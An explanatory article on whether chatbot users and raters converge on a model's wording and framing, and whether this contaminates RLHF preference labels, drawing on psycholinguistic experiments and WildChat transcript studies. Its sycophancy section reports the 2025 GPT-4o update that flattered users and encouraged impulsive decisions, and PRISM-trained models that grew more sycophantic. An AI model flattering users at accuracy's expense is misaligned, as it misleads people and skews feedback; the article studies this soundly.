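# Do people take on a chatbot's words and views, and does this bias the feedback that trains it?

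## How do conversations with a chatbot become training feedback?

Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, programs that write by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. Developers first train a model on a very large body of writing, then adjust it, partly using people's judgements of its answers. The best-known way to use these judgements is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains the model to produce answers that people will probably prefer.

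Many of the people who judge a model's answers have just been talking with it. People in conversation often pick up each other's words, and sometimes the framing or opinions that come with them. *Convergence* is when a person adopts a conversation partner's words, framing or judgement, and *mirroring* is when a model adopts the user's words or views. If people converge with a chatbot and then rate it, their ratings may favour what the chatbot already does, and a model trained on those ratings may do it more.

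### From a choice to a changed model

After its first stage of training, a language model does little besides continue text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on the method, gives an example. Llama 3.1 405B Base, a model at this stage, received the opening of a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. It filled in George W. Bush, then continued with text about executive orders, gambling law and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, a model with later training, answered in two sentences.

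The later training follows a method that OpenAI established in 2022 with its InstructGPT model. Developers first train the model on well-written answers to questions, so that it answers instead of rambling. The model then writes two or more answers to the same prompt, and a person picks the one they prefer. This recorded choice is a *preference label*. A *rater* is anyone whose judgement of a model's output is recorded, whether a paid annotator or an ordinary user. A second model, the *reward model*, learns from these labels to predict which answers people will prefer, and it gives each answer a single score. Finally, the language model being trained, called the *policy*, writes answers to new prompts. The reward model scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely.

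In that last step, the reward model stands in for the raters on prompts that none of them saw, and no person reads anything. A leaning that many raters share can therefore affect training well beyond the conversations in which they showed it.

A preference label also holds very little information. As Lambert points out, the chosen answer only has to be better than the alternative on the screen, and both may be wrong. Some interfaces let raters mark how strongly they prefer an answer, on a scale of five or eight steps, but Anthropic's early work on Claude reduced its eight steps to a binary label before training the reward model. The label also doesn't record whether the rater chose an answer for its accuracy, its tone or a familiar phrase.

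Developers prefer to collect labels on text from the model they are training or from closely related models. Lambert calls this an important but not well-documented assumption of the field. It raises a concern about convergence because the text that might influence raters comes from the same family of models that their labels will help train.

RLHF is now one part of a longer training process. A popular variant, direct preference optimisation, drops the reward model and adjusts the chatbot's model directly from the preference labels. Other training uses automatic checks, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct, instead of raters' opinions. AI models also supply many of the preference judgements that people once gave. Lambert says that the balance between human and AI labels in the latest models is not public, but that leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive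 advantage. Any effect of convergence should therefore show up mostly where training still depends on human preferences, such as in tone, emphasis, advice and contested questions.

### What raters have read before they judge

*Exposure* is what a rater has read or heard from a model before giving a label. It varies a good deal between methods of collecting feedback.

Paid raters are most exposed to a chatbot's earlier answers when they hold the conversation themselves. In the interface that Anthropic used for its early RLHF work, a rater chatted with the model and chose between two answers. When raters choose at every turn, the conversation normally continues from the chosen answer. By the fifth turn, a rater choosing between two answers each time has read eight earlier answers, and the four that remain in the conversation are the ones the rater preferred. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues,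 2026) describes a similar design for the academic PRISM dataset, in which participants rated answers from up to four models and then continued with the one they had rated highest.

Companies still collect feedback this way. Business Insider's *Inside the Unseen Operation to Turbocharge Claude Code* (2026) describes a project in which about 1,000 software engineers, working through the contractor Snorkel AI, help improve Anthropic's coding tool. The engineers write a request, receive two sets of code, choose the one they prefer and then send follow-up prompts. Two of them said they were paid $280 for a task that took about an hour. In one task, engineers had to judge the code's correctness, security, reliability and maintainability. Raters are less likely to borrow a model's opinions on these criteria than on politics, although an hour of working with its code could plausibly change what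 they find easy to maintain.

Anthropic describes its paid raters only briefly. The system card released with Claude 4 in 2025 states that workers on outside platforms help through "preference selection", according to Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*. ConductAtlas' *Provision record* quotes the same wording from the card for Claude Opus 4.8. Neither passage makes clear whether these workers chat with the model first or compare finished pairs of answers, and the difference matters a great deal to whether their feedback is biased.

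Raters who compare pairs of finished answers have less exposure to the chatbot's words and views. For *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), an open dataset from NVIDIA, three to five annotators independently judged only the last answer in each conversation. The prompts came from an existing dataset, so the annotators had not written the user's side themselves. They still had some exposure, though low, because they read the model's earlier turns as context. Lambert mentions an open question, inspired by the researcher John Schulman, about whether the person who writes a prompt should also label the answers. Splitting the two jobs might reduce flattery in the data, but it makes long conversations hard to collect because someone has to choose an answer before the next prompt can follow.

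Public comparison sites let anyone judge chatbot answers, as paid raters do. On Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena and then LMArena, a visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes. The company sells evaluations based on this feedback to AI laboratories. It has named Google, Meta, Alibaba and OpenAI among the developers whose models it tests, and some models appear on the site under code names before release. Sacra's business analysis *Arena Public Evaluation Infrastructure* reports that Arena also shares some user feedback with developers.

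According to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), 61.4% of Arena's data went to the makers of proprietary models. In a controlled experiment from the same paper, raising the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70% increased its win rate on ArenaHard, a related benchmark, from 23.5% to 49.9%. The experiment shows how much a developer could gain by training on Arena data, but it does not establish which developers do so.

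The French government runs a similar site, compar:IA. Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues (2026) report in *compar:IA* that it had collected more than 250,000 votes by February 2026. Users see two answers without the models' names, can continue the conversation as long as they like, and can then vote on the whole exchange or react to single messages. Hiding the names keeps brands from influencing the votes, but users still see the models' wording throughout the conversation. The votes are open data intended for both training and evaluation, though the licence bars developers from training on proprietary models' answers.

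A chatbot's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons collect feedback from people who did not set out to be raters. They may click after one answer or after fifty, and they have no second answer to compare. OpenAI used these clicks as a reward signal in a 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. It also counts them, along with side-by-side choices, when it tests new versions on a small group of users. Anthropic may train on them too. For its commercial products, *Is my data used for model training?* says that Anthropic stores the entire conversation for up to five years when a user clicks either button. Separately, Anthropic's *Updates to our consumer terms* (2025) let ordinary users choose whether their chats are used for training. An unrated chat is not a preference label, however, and Anthropic has not disclosed how much each kind of data contributes.

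Some annotators start from a category, score or correction suggested by a model, which they then accept or change. The exposure may last only seconds, but the annotator reads a ready-made version of the judgement they are there to supply. Outsiders cannot tell how common this is in the training of commercial chatbots. Stanford CRFM, for instance, gave Anthropic a score of zero on disclosure of the instructions it gives its data workers.

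### Words, framing and judgement

Suppose a user asks a chatbot about Friday's train strike. The chatbot calls the strike "industrial action" and describes the "disruption to services". The user then asks, "How long will the disruption from the industrial action last?"

The user has certainly adopted the system's wording, replacing "strike" with "industrial action", which refers to the same event in this conversation. Perhaps the user's view of the event hasn't changed, and they only reused a term they had seen the system handle.

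The assistant's phrase "disruption to services" also introduces a framing. *Framing* is the choice of which aspects of a matter to name and stress, and it can change while the facts stay the same. The phrase emphasizes the cancelled trains and omits the pay dispute. The user adopts that emphasis in their new question, which is about delays but might have been about what the drivers want.

A *judgement shift* is a change in what a person believes or prefers after contact with the model, as distinct from a change in their wording. The user's judgement would have shifted if they had sympathised with the drivers before the conversation and now thought the drivers should go back to work. A researcher could not establish this from the typed question, and would have to ask for the user's opinion before and after the conversation and compare the change with that of people who had read a differently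 worded answer.

Suppose the chatbot offers two replies to the follow-up question, one about timetables and one that also explains the drivers' demands, and the user picks the first. The user may have chosen it because they adopted the chatbot's framing, or because they need to get to work. Or the chatbot may have correctly told them that the last train leaves at six, in which case they now have good reason to care about timetables and the conversation has improved the label.

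The harmful case is *contamination*, a systematic difference between the labels people give after exposure and the labels they would have given without it, where the difference does not reflect better information. (In machine learning, the word more often refers to test questions that have leaked into training data, which is a separate problem.) The difference must be systematic because random mistakes by many raters tend to cancel out. Researchers can't observe the same rater both with and without a conversation, so they have to compare randomly assigned groups of raters. The condition about better information is the hardest to apply, because a rater who has spent an hour with a model may have absorbed its habits and also learned where it makes mistakes.

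### Sycophancy

*Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice. A sycophantic assistant would tell a user who supports the strike that the drivers are right, and tell a user who opposes it that the drivers are wrong. In convergence, the user moves toward the assistant instead. Both end in agreement, so a transcript that shows only the agreement can mislead a reader about which one moved.

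Sycophancy is also the best public example of user feedback making a model worse. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o trained partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions, and OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed the problem on focusing too much on short-term feedback. In a longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it judged that several changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check, and that user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses". OpenAI's tests before the release had not caught the problem, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it.

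### Four links

The worry about convergence and training is a chain of four claims:

1. People who talk with a chatbot adopt its words.
2. Its framings and judgements follow.
3. The labels that these people give shift toward what the chatbot already does.
4. Training on the shifted labels amplifies the shift in the next model.

Each claim needs its own evidence, and evidence for one only weakly supports the next. Counts of shared words in transcripts are evidence for the first claim only. Testing the second requires measuring what people think before and after a conversation. Testing the third requires comparing how raters who have talked with a model and raters who have not label the same pairs of answers. Lambert lists a closely related question, whether repeated labelling changes a rater's own preferences, among the field's open problems. A rater might also choose an answer merely because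 its vocabulary has become familiar, which would shift the labels without any change in the rater's opinions.

The fourth claim already has indirect support from the GPT-4o episode and from a study by Kirk and colleagues, who trained models on the PRISM ratings and brought back 530 of the original participants to test them blind. The participants preferred these models to a generic one, but the models were also more sycophantic, wordier and more likely to seek a relationship with the user. So training does pass raters' tastes on to a model, and can exaggerate them. Neither case separates the tastes people brought to the conversation from any they picked up in it.

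## Do people adopt a computer's words, and why?

The first claim in the chain is that people who talk with a chatbot adopt its words. Psychologists were testing a version of it by the early 1990s, using very limited systems or people who pretended to be such systems. These experiments have an advantage over transcripts of real chats. The researchers planned the computer's wording in advance, so when both sides ended up with the same word, they could tell that the human had moved. (Linguists usually call convergence "alignment", a word with another meaning in AI, and it appears in many of their titles.)

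### How two people settle on a word

Most things have several possible names. Someone who wants to get rid of a file might try "delete", "erase", "kill" or "trash". Brennan (1996), in *Lexical Entrainment in Spontaneous Dialog*, cites research in which two people naming the same computer command chose the same term only 7 to 18% of the time.

Within a single conversation, much of this variety disappears because the two speakers settle on the same terms for the same things, which psychologists call *lexical entrainment*. In 1987 Simon Garrod and Anthony Anderson had pairs of people play a cooperative maze game in which the players kept telling each other where they were. A player could describe a path ("I'm two along, four up") or give coordinates ("I'm at B4"), and the other player tended to use the same kind of description. Partners also came to agree on what the descriptions meant, for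 example that counting began at the bottom left corner of the maze. They seldom discussed any of this. *Linguistic alignment between people and computers*, a review of the early experiments by Branigan, Pickering and colleagues (2010), reports that when players did negotiate a term openly, they often ended up using a different one.

Brennan and Herbert Clark used picture cards to find out why people stick with a term. Two people who could not see each other had to put identical sets of cards in the same order by talking. The first set had only one shoe, one dog, one car and one fish, so "shoe" was enough. The second set added more of each, and the players switched to more exact names such as "pennyloafer". Then the first set came back. Speakers who chose the simplest adequate name each time would have returned to "shoe", but in 46 to 52% of cases the players used the same term as in the second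 set, even after an average of 11 references to other objects. Terms had to match closely to count as the same, so "the big red dog with the tongue" did not match "the big red dog with the tongue hanging out".

Brennan and Clark explained this as a *conceptual pact*, a temporary agreement between the players to think of an object in a particular way. Players kept using the longer names more often after four rounds with the second set than after one. They also returned to simple names more readily with a new partner. One player said "a fish with different colors" to a new partner, who cut in with "yeah", and the pair said "fish" from then on. Listeners expect their partners to keep to these pacts. In a later eye-tracking study, a partner called an object "the shiny cylinder", and then either that partner or a new one called it "the silver pipe". Listeners took longer to look at the object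 when the original partner used the new name.

In a pact, two speakers agree on how to think about a thing as well as what to call it. A speaker who says "pennyloafer" proposes a way of looking at the shoe, and a partner who repeats the word accepts that view. If people form pacts with chatbots, then someone who adopts a chatbot's word also accepts a little of its framing.

### Brennan's database experiments

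Brennan and colleagues also ran two experiments on whether people adopt a computer's terms. Students at the State University of New York at Stony Brook questioned a small database to fill the gaps in a spreadsheet about imaginary people. The spreadsheet had no labels, so the students had to find their own words for the missing information. One experiment simulated a text system and the other a speech system with a synthesised voice. In both, a person secretly controlled the system (the "Wizard of Oz" method).

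A student might ask, "what college does Aida attend?" A third of the answers kept the student's term. Another third replaced it without comment, as in "the school Aida attends is Williams". Brennan, following the conversation analyst Gail Jefferson, calls this an *embedded correction*. In the remaining third, which used an *exposed correction*, the system first asked "by college, do you mean school?" and answered once the student had said yes. The order in which students filled in the spreadsheet determined whether they referred to the same item again immediately or after several others.

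Students adopted the system's term this often:

| Condition | Text | Speech |
|---|---|---|
| After an embedded correction | 37% | 58% |
| After an exposed correction | 94% | 88% |
| Next reference immediate | 72% | 87% |
| Next reference delayed | 59% | 59% |

The high figures for exposed corrections are not surprising, because the system had just signalled a problem with the student's word. With an embedded correction, the system answered the question without signalling a problem, so the students could have kept saying "college". They still changed their term more than a third of the time in text and more than half of the time in speech.

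Brennan used the delay to separate two reasons people might adopt a word. If they repeat it only because they have just come across it, they should stop after a few other topics, whereas the delay should matter less if they chose the word deliberately. Adoption fell with the delay but remained common, which suggests that both reasons play a part. After embedded corrections, the delay made twice as much difference in speech (38 percentage points) as in text (19).

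Brennan compared the 58% for embedded corrections in speech with the 46 to 52% from the picture cards, and concluded that people are at least as likely to adopt a computer's terms as a person's. The comparison is loose because the card players were keeping a term they had helped to establish, whereas the students were giving up their own. Brennan also did not compare the two figures statistically, as Cowan, Branigan and colleagues point out in *Voice anthropomorphism, interlocutor modelling and alignment effects on syntactic choices* (2015).

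Brennan also did not assume a common cause. Most systems of the time could not negotiate about words, and users probably knew it. In a master's thesis on the question from the same department, Justina Ohaeri proposed that people adopt a system's terms to avoid errors, because they expect it to be inflexible.

### One script, two supposed partners

Branigan and colleagues used a picture game to isolate the effect of what people believe about a partner. Participants sat at a computer terminal and took turns with a partner who was supposedly in another room. One typed the name of an object and the other picked the matching picture. The researchers led participants to think that the partner was either a person or a computer. It was always a program that followed a script, so only the participants' beliefs about it differed.

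Each object had one name that people strongly prefer and another that is acceptable but unusual, such as "bench" and "seat". In the more demanding version, participants first named the object twice, typing "bench" as expected, and saw each time that their partner had chosen the right picture. Then the partner called the same object "seat". On their next turn, participants typed "seat" 67% of the time if they believed their partner was a computer and 15% of the time if they believed it was a person.

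That is a very large difference for a change in what people believe about the partner. *The role of beliefs in lexical alignment* (Branigan, Pickering and colleagues, 2011) reports five other experiments, some typed and some spoken. People adopted words from both kinds of partner, but more from supposed computers. According to Cowan and colleagues, another team later found the same pattern in German.

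### Three explanations

Branigan and colleagues set out three reasons why someone might repeat a partner's word, and more than one can apply at once.

The simplest explanation is *priming*. Reading "seat" activates the word in memory and makes it easier to retrieve for a while. This doesn't depend on the speaker's opinion of the partner, and the speaker usually doesn't notice it. If priming alone explained why people adopt words, a word would have the same effect whether it seemed to come from a person or a machine. The effect should also shrink as more words come between reading the word and having a chance to use it.

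People may also repeat a partner's word to make sure the partner understands. A partner who has just used "seat" presumably knows it, but may not know "bench". Heather Bortfeld and Brennan observed native English speakers adopting clumsy phrases, such as "the chair that can go back and forth" for a rocking chair, from non-native speakers who were having difficulty. If this is the reason, people should adopt words most from the partners who seem least capable, and should stop doing so once a partner has understood words they chose themselves.

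The other possible reason is *social affiliation*. People copy those they like or want to please, and replacing a partner's word can seem impolite. Copying does appear to please people. In one experiment, waitresses earned larger tips when they repeated orders exactly than when they paraphrased them. People are also polite to computers in some ways, such as when they rate them. But they have no obvious reason to be more polite to a computer than to a person, so if social affiliation is the reason, they should adopt a computer's words no more than they adopt a person's.

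The gap between 67% and 15% rules out priming as a full explanation, since both groups read the same words at the same intervals. It also counts against social affiliation, which predicts either no difference or the opposite one. The wish to be understood predicts the right direction, but participants had already seen twice that "bench" worked. Branigan and colleagues answer that people have little idea what a computer knows. A person can guess from a few words how much English a non-native speaker is likely to understand, but a program may handle the vocabulary of financial instruments and fail on an everyday noun. So people play safe by using whatever word the computer used last.

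Participants might instead have believed that "seat" was the correct label and treated the computer as the authority on it. This would matter for feedback, because people who use a word only to accommodate a limited machine keep their own opinion of the word, whereas people who accept a correction change their opinion, even if only about what to call a bench.

### Does it matter how capable the computer seems?

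Jamie Pearson and colleagues used the same kind of game but told all participants that their partner was a computer. While waiting for the program to start, participants saw one of two screens. The "Basic version" screen showed a 1987 copyright date and a made-up magazine review that mentioned the program's limited features and low price. The "Advanced version: Professional edition" screen showed the current year and a review that stressed its high price and sophisticated technology. The program then behaved identically in both conditions and made no errors.

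Participants later rated the advanced version as more competent, yet they had adopted more words from the basic one. If they had been deferring to an authority, they should have adopted more from the advanced version. This is good evidence that people adopt a computer's words in large part because they want to be understood.

Speakers make similar allowances for other people, but they seem quicker to drop them. *Lexical alignment to non-native speakers*, by Ivanova, Branigan and colleagues, includes an experiment in which speakers of British English reused more words from non-native partners than from native ones, but only when they got no evidence of how well their partner was doing. Wu and Cai (2026), in *A model of rational interlocutors*, describe a Mandarin experiment in which adults reused more words from partners they believed were children or non-native adults than from partners they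 believed were native adults.

Evidence of success seems to matter less with computers, since Pearson's participants saw the computer make only correct choices and still treated the basic version as if it might fail. The game was short, so they may have had too little reason to change their minds. People do respond to a computer's performance in some ways. For example, users sped up when an animated character spoke fast, but less so if it seemed to have trouble understanding them.

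Ostrand, Ferreira and Piorkowski, in *Rapid Lexical Alignment to a Conversational Agent* (2023), made success depend on the user's choice of words. Students ordered supplies for a company with a simulated conversational agent. First the agent ordered eight items by name and the student picked the matching pictures, and then the student ordered the same items. Where an item had two common names, the agent always used the less popular one, such as "sofa" where most people say "couch". For one group of students, the agent recognised only its own word and returned an error message for "couch". For another group it recognised "couch" half the time, at random, and for a third it always did. A control group ordered the items without first seeing the agent's names.

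The control group used the less popular names 21.7% of the time. Students whose agent recognised only its own words used them 76.4% of the time, those with the erratic agent 72.2%, and those whose agent recognised both names 66.5%. Exposure to the agent's words therefore raised their use by about 45 percentage points even when adopting them brought no advantage. Use was about ten points higher still when the agent recognised only its own words. The students adopted the agent's words from the start, and their use of them did not change significantly over the six rounds.

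Ostrand and colleagues infer that people may expect such systems to understand little, and so adopt the systems' words by default. That fits Pearson's result, but Ostrand's experiment didn't include a partner presented as human, so it can't show how much of the 45 points came from low expectations of a machine. Some students may just have learned what this agent called things.

Priming could also have contributed. The researchers think priming alone is an unlikely explanation, because an average of seven other items came between reading a name and typing one, and because priming should have been equal in all three groups. The second argument is a good reason to doubt that priming caused the ten-point difference between groups, but it doesn't show how much priming contributed to the other 45 points.

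### When the partner makes no difference

If people match a computer's language to be understood, they should do so mainly where the choice of language affects understanding. Researchers can test this with grammar, because two constructions can describe the same event equally well. For example, "the chef handing the swimmer the jug" means the same as "the chef handing the jug to the swimmer".

In a typed version of the picture game, Branigan and colleagues found that participants tended to reuse the grammatical construction they had just read. They did this more when they believed their partner was a computer rather than a human, but only when their own description needed the same verb. The researchers suggest that repeating the verb drew attention to the two possible constructions, which allowed people to choose between them deliberately.

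Cowan and colleagues ran a spoken version of the test. They gave 14 people a human partner, 14 a computer with a robotic voice, and 14 a computer with a more human-like voice. In a preliminary survey, listeners had expected a computer with the human-like voice to be more advanced, flexible and competent than one with the robotic voice. Participants used a construction more often after their partner had used it than after their partner had used the alternative, by 12 percentage points with the human, 15 with the robotic voice and 20 with the human-like voice. This measure of convergence did not differ significantly between the three groups.

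In a second experiment, the partner sometimes used an unusual construction such as "the square that's red". Participants used such constructions in only about 2% of their descriptions, but did so more often just after hearing one. The partner's identity again made no significant difference.

Cowan and colleagues take these results as support for priming. With 14 people in each group, the first experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference. Still, the pattern doesn't support the idea that people converge because they want to be understood. If they were adapting to a limited machine, they should have converged most with the robotic voice, but in both experiments measured convergence was highest with the more human-like voice.

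As with grammar, people copy other habits of style from computers as well as from people. In 1991 Brennan found that people typed longer questions when their partner gave longer answers, whether they believed the partner was a person or a computer. Wu and Cai describe three later experiments on needless detail, such as writing "the blue square" when the screen shows only one square. People added more such detail when their partner did, and the partner's supposed identity had no detectable effect on how much they copied.

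People can even pick up a word from someone they aren't talking to. *Lexical alignment in triadic communication* (2015) describes an experiment with 40 pairs of German speakers. In each pair, one person, the instructor, told their partner where to place pictures, while a recorded voice over headphones told the instructor which picture came next. Sometimes the voice said, for example, "haircut" where the partner had earlier said "hair". The instructors overwhelmingly used the word they had just heard, although their partner had to find the picture.

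Priming explains this well, but the voice was also giving the instructions, so speakers may have assumed its names were correct. Concern for the listener also had some influence. Speakers kept to their partner's word more often for abstract shapes, where an unfamiliar name could cause confusion, than for drawings of ordinary objects.

Priming therefore seems to explain most of the convergence in sentence structure, length and level of detail, while beliefs about the partner add substantially to the convergence in individual words. Wu and Cai argue that people in the older experiments converged more with computers than with other people because they believed computers were poor at language, so this extra convergence should weaken with large language models. The first studies of such models broadly support this prediction, but it gives no reason to expect a similar decline in the convergence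 that comes from priming.

### A null result with robots

Beckner, Rácz and colleagues (2016), in *Participants conform to humans but not to humanoid robots*, found no reliable convergence with robots. They adapted Solomon Asch's experiments from the 1950s, in which people gave wrong answers about the lengths of lines after hearing others do so. Each participant sat at the end of a row of four actors or four small humanoid robots, and all five took turns reading a verb aloud and giving its past tense. In the main part of the experiment, the actors and robots always used the regular "-ed" ending, even where standard English does not allow it, as in "runned". The robots played recordings of the same actors' voices.

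For verbs with only an irregular past tense, people who did the task alone used an "-ed" form 6% of the time, compared with 11% for those with robots and 27% for those with human actors. For verbs that allow both forms, such as "dived" and "dove", the figures were 39%, 43% and 59%. Only those with human actors differed significantly from those who worked alone. Participants also compared lines, as in Asch's original experiments, and the robots' wrong answers had no significant effect on that task either.

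The researchers conclude that this kind of convergence is social. That seems right for the human groups, since nobody needed to say "runned" to be understood. But the result with robots doesn't contradict Brennan's or Branigan's, because the participants were not talking with the robots and had no reason to help them understand. The study could also have missed a small effect, since the robot group had only 19 people.

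The null result is harder to reconcile with priming. Participants heard the same endings in the same voices from robots and from people, yet only the people had a clear influence. Priming might depend on the attention people give to a partner whose words they have to act on. The task also required participants to apply a pattern to a different verb, which may be harder than repeating a word.

### How long does an adopted word last?

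An adopted word is more of a concern for feedback if a rater keeps it for a whole session than if they drop it within a minute. The students in Brennan's study still used the system's term 59% of the time after several references to other items. In the experiments that Branigan and colleagues published in 2011, people adopted names their partner had used eight turns earlier. Those intervals were minutes at most, but *Persistent Lexical Entrainment in HRI*, by Brandstetter, Sandoval and colleagues, reports that people kept using a robot's words after their interaction with it had ended. Three of these researchers also worked on the study with the null result.

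How well a word suits the subject also seems to matter. In *Nontrivial Lexical Convergence in a Geography-Themed Game*, Bergqvist, Manuvinakurike and colleagues (2020) had 32 American English speakers describe the positions of countries on a world map to an agent called Nellie. The players thought Nellie was autonomous, but a researcher was operating it. For the first four countries, Nellie used no spatial terms, and the researcher noted which ones the player preferred. For the next four, Nellie asked follow-up questions in the opposite style, and then stopped. For some players, the two styles were "next to" and "borders", and for others they were compass directions and terms such as "left" and "above".

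Players did not use "borders" at first. While Nellie was using it, it rose to 31% of the spatial terms the researchers counted, and it was still at 26% afterwards. "Next to" rose from 1% to 28%, then fell to 5%. Compass directions rose from 15% to 53%, and reached 65% after Nellie stopped using them. Terms such as "left" and "above" also became more common among players who encountered them, but that increase was not statistically significant and partly reversed.

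Bergqvist and colleagues suggest that players were judging whether the new wording made sense for a map. The evidence is weak, with only six to ten players in each group. If they are right, someone who keeps saying "west of Hungary" after the agent has stopped may have decided that compass directions describe a map better, rather than be humouring a limited machine.

### What adopted words mean for feedback

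In the earlier train strike example, a user adopted the chatbot's term "industrial action". These experiments suggest several reasons why someone might do that, and the reasons have different effects on the labels that person gives.

The user may have come to think that "industrial action" is the proper term, much as Bergqvist's players seem to have accepted compass directions. That would be a change of judgement, though perhaps only about wording. If the user later preferred answers because they contain the term, that would be contamination unless the user had learned something from the change.

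Some words also imply an opinion, and people may refuse to use them for that reason. Branigan and colleagues mention a manslaughter trial in which the opposing sides disagreed over whether to say "fetus" or "unborn child". "Industrial action" is less obviously partisan, so a user may adopt it without considering whether it favours one side. Even when two speakers use the same word, they may mean different things by it. Garrod and Aileen Clark found that children did this with words such as "square", and misunderstood each other as a result.

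Through priming, a familiar word might sway a rater's label without changing the rater's opinion, because an answer that contains the word may be easier to read. This is a conjecture, since the experiments measured which words people produced, not which of two answers they chose.

The user may also have said "industrial action" only to be sure the chatbot would understand. In that case, their view of the strike need not have changed. This motive also has no obvious way to affect a preference label, because a person who clicks on the better of two answers does not have to phrase anything for the machine. Adopting a program's words does not necessarily mean approving of it, since Pearson's participants took more words from the version of the program that they rated as less competent.

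## Do users of large language models converge on the model's language?

Unlike Brennan's scripted experiments, transcripts of ordinary chats don't show who adopted whose word. If a user and a chatbot both say "framework", either may have taken the word from the other, or they may just be discussing software frameworks. Researchers who work with transcripts therefore have to estimate how often the word would have come up anyway.

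### A score for each side

In *Accommodation Goes Both Ways*, Blevins (2026) compared how closely users follow ChatGPT's language with how closely people follow each other's. The ChatGPT sample came from WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations that users agreed to share. Blevins took up to 5,000 conversations in each of eight languages: English, French, Spanish, Portuguese, Italian, Russian, Chinese and Turkish. The conversations between people came from two English collections that predate ChatGPT. DailyDialog contains everyday conversations written by language learners, and the Ubuntu Dialogue Corpus contains chat logs of people getting technical help with the Ubuntu operating system.

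The measure comes from earlier work by Cristian Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Lillian Lee:

**score = P(reply has the feature, given that the partner's turn had it) − P(reply has the feature)**

A feature is anything a turn can contain or lack, such as a particular noun. In an invented example, users say "framework" in 12% of their replies overall and in 26% of the replies that come right after the model uses it. The score is 0.26 − 0.12 = 0.14. A score of zero would mean the model's use of the word made no difference, and a negative score would mean users tended to avoid the word after the model used it. Swapping the roles gives a separate score for how closely the model follows the user.

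Blevins applied this to the 100 most common nouns in each collection, keeping only nouns with at least one synonym where a dictionary was available, so that the speaker had a choice. The other features were nine classes of function words, such as pronouns, articles and negations, which people choose mostly without thinking. These are the average scores for English:

| Who is replying | Nouns | Function words |
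|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, to users | 0.442 | 0.068 |
| Users, to ChatGPT | 0.141 | 0.035 |
| DailyDialog speakers | 0.132 | 0.036 |
| Ubuntu, people asking for help | 0.104 | 0.022 |
| Ubuntu, people giving help | 0.103 | 0.020 |

Users converged on ChatGPT's language about as much as people converge on each other's. ChatGPT converged more on its users' language, scoring about three times as high as they did on nouns and twice as high on function words. It also converged more than users did in the other seven languages, where its noun scores ranged from 0.360 to 0.590 and theirs from 0.107 to 0.144.

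Negation was an exception to the similarity between users and other people. Users scored 0.081 on words such as "not", while the scores in both human collections were close to zero. ChatGPT scored 0.213, and Blevins suggests that this may have raised the users' score.

The scores did not consistently rise as conversations went on. Blevins tested 32 trends, one for each combination of language, side and type of feature. Ten were statistically significant, some upward and others downward. English-speaking users showed no significant trend for nouns or function words.

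### What can raise or lower the scores

Shared topics can produce a high score even if neither side adopts the other's words. Suppose a fifth of all conversations are about software, and the word "framework" appears only in those. In these conversations, users include it in 30% of their messages and the model includes it in 90% of its much longer replies, each regardless of what the other has just said. The users' score is then 0.30 − 0.06 = 0.24, and the model's is 0.90 − 0.18 = 0.72.

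In this example the model's score is three times the users' only because its longer replies have more room for the word. The real exchanges with ChatGPT were more than ten times as long as those in either human collection, so some of the gap between 0.442 and 0.141 could reflect length and topic instead of mirroring. Long replies can also hide convergence on function words. If almost every model reply contains an article, almost every user message follows a reply with an article, which leaves little to compare.

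Mirroring also inflates the users' score. If a user introduces the word "framework", the model repeats it, and the user keeps using it, the formula counts this as the user following the model.

The formula also cannot detect a user giving up an earlier term, which is what Brennan's experiments measured. It counts someone who has said "school" all along the same as someone who dropped "college" for it after reading the model's answer. A better test on transcripts would look for cases where the user used one term for something, the model used another, and the user then had to refer to it again.

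Pasted text can also be mistaken for convergence. Someone who pastes the model's draft back for another revision repeats all its nouns without having adopted them. *Who Accommodates Whom?* (Chen, Guan and Jeong, 2026) studied WildChat conversations. The median user message had 18 words, but the average was 324 because some users pasted in very long prompts.

These problems mostly raise the users' noun score, and some of them, such as the model echoing the user, are less common in conversations between people. The users' slightly higher score (0.141, against 0.132 for DailyDialog speakers) is therefore no reason to think that people follow ChatGPT more than they follow each other. The ChatGPT conversations also came from one company's older models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, and Blevins had human conversations for comparison only in English.

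### A slow drift in pronouns

Chen and colleagues did find that users moved closer to the model over time, but only in their use of pronouns. They analysed 1,319 English conversations with GPT-4o, a later model, each with at least five exchanges. For each user message, they calculated how often each of ten classes of function words appeared, then compared these rates with those in the model's previous reply and in a random model reply from a different conversation. If users' style only resembled ChatGPT's in general, their messages would be equally similar to both replies, so the difference between the two measures how much users resembled the particular replies they had been reading.

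On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, the average gap was 0.037 for users and, when the comparison was reversed, 0.068 for the model. The model did most of its adapting in its first reply, where the gap was 0.171, and the gap then settled at the lower level. The users' gap widened by about 0.004 with each turn.

Only two of the ten word classes accounted for this widening, words such as "you" and words such as "I" and "me". Users moved toward the model's rates of use, which were low for "I" and moderate for "you". Their use of the other eight classes, which included articles, prepositions and conjunctions, did not drift significantly. The change was small even for pronouns, at 0.22 standard deviations over nine turns for "you" and 0.14 for "I". Similarity to the model rose in only 50.2% of conversations. The drift was clearest in a mixed group that included casual chat, role play and translation,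 and there was none in conversations about code.

Part of the drift may come from the way conversations progress rather than from convergence. Chen and colleagues found that in recorded telephone calls, strangers also said "I" less as the conversation went on. A user who has finished explaining their situation has fewer reasons to say "I", and this alone would bring them closer to a model that seldom says it. The drift in "you" is harder to explain this way. An experiment could settle whether users are converging on the model's language by changing the model's pronouns halfway through a conversation and checking whether users follow.

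Blevins points out that the flat trend and this slow drift can both be right, because the two studies measured different things. Blevins measured how strongly users respond to the model's latest turn, while Chen and colleagues measured how similar the user and model have become. If a user picks up a little from every reply and keeps some of it, the response to each reply stays the same while the similarity grows.

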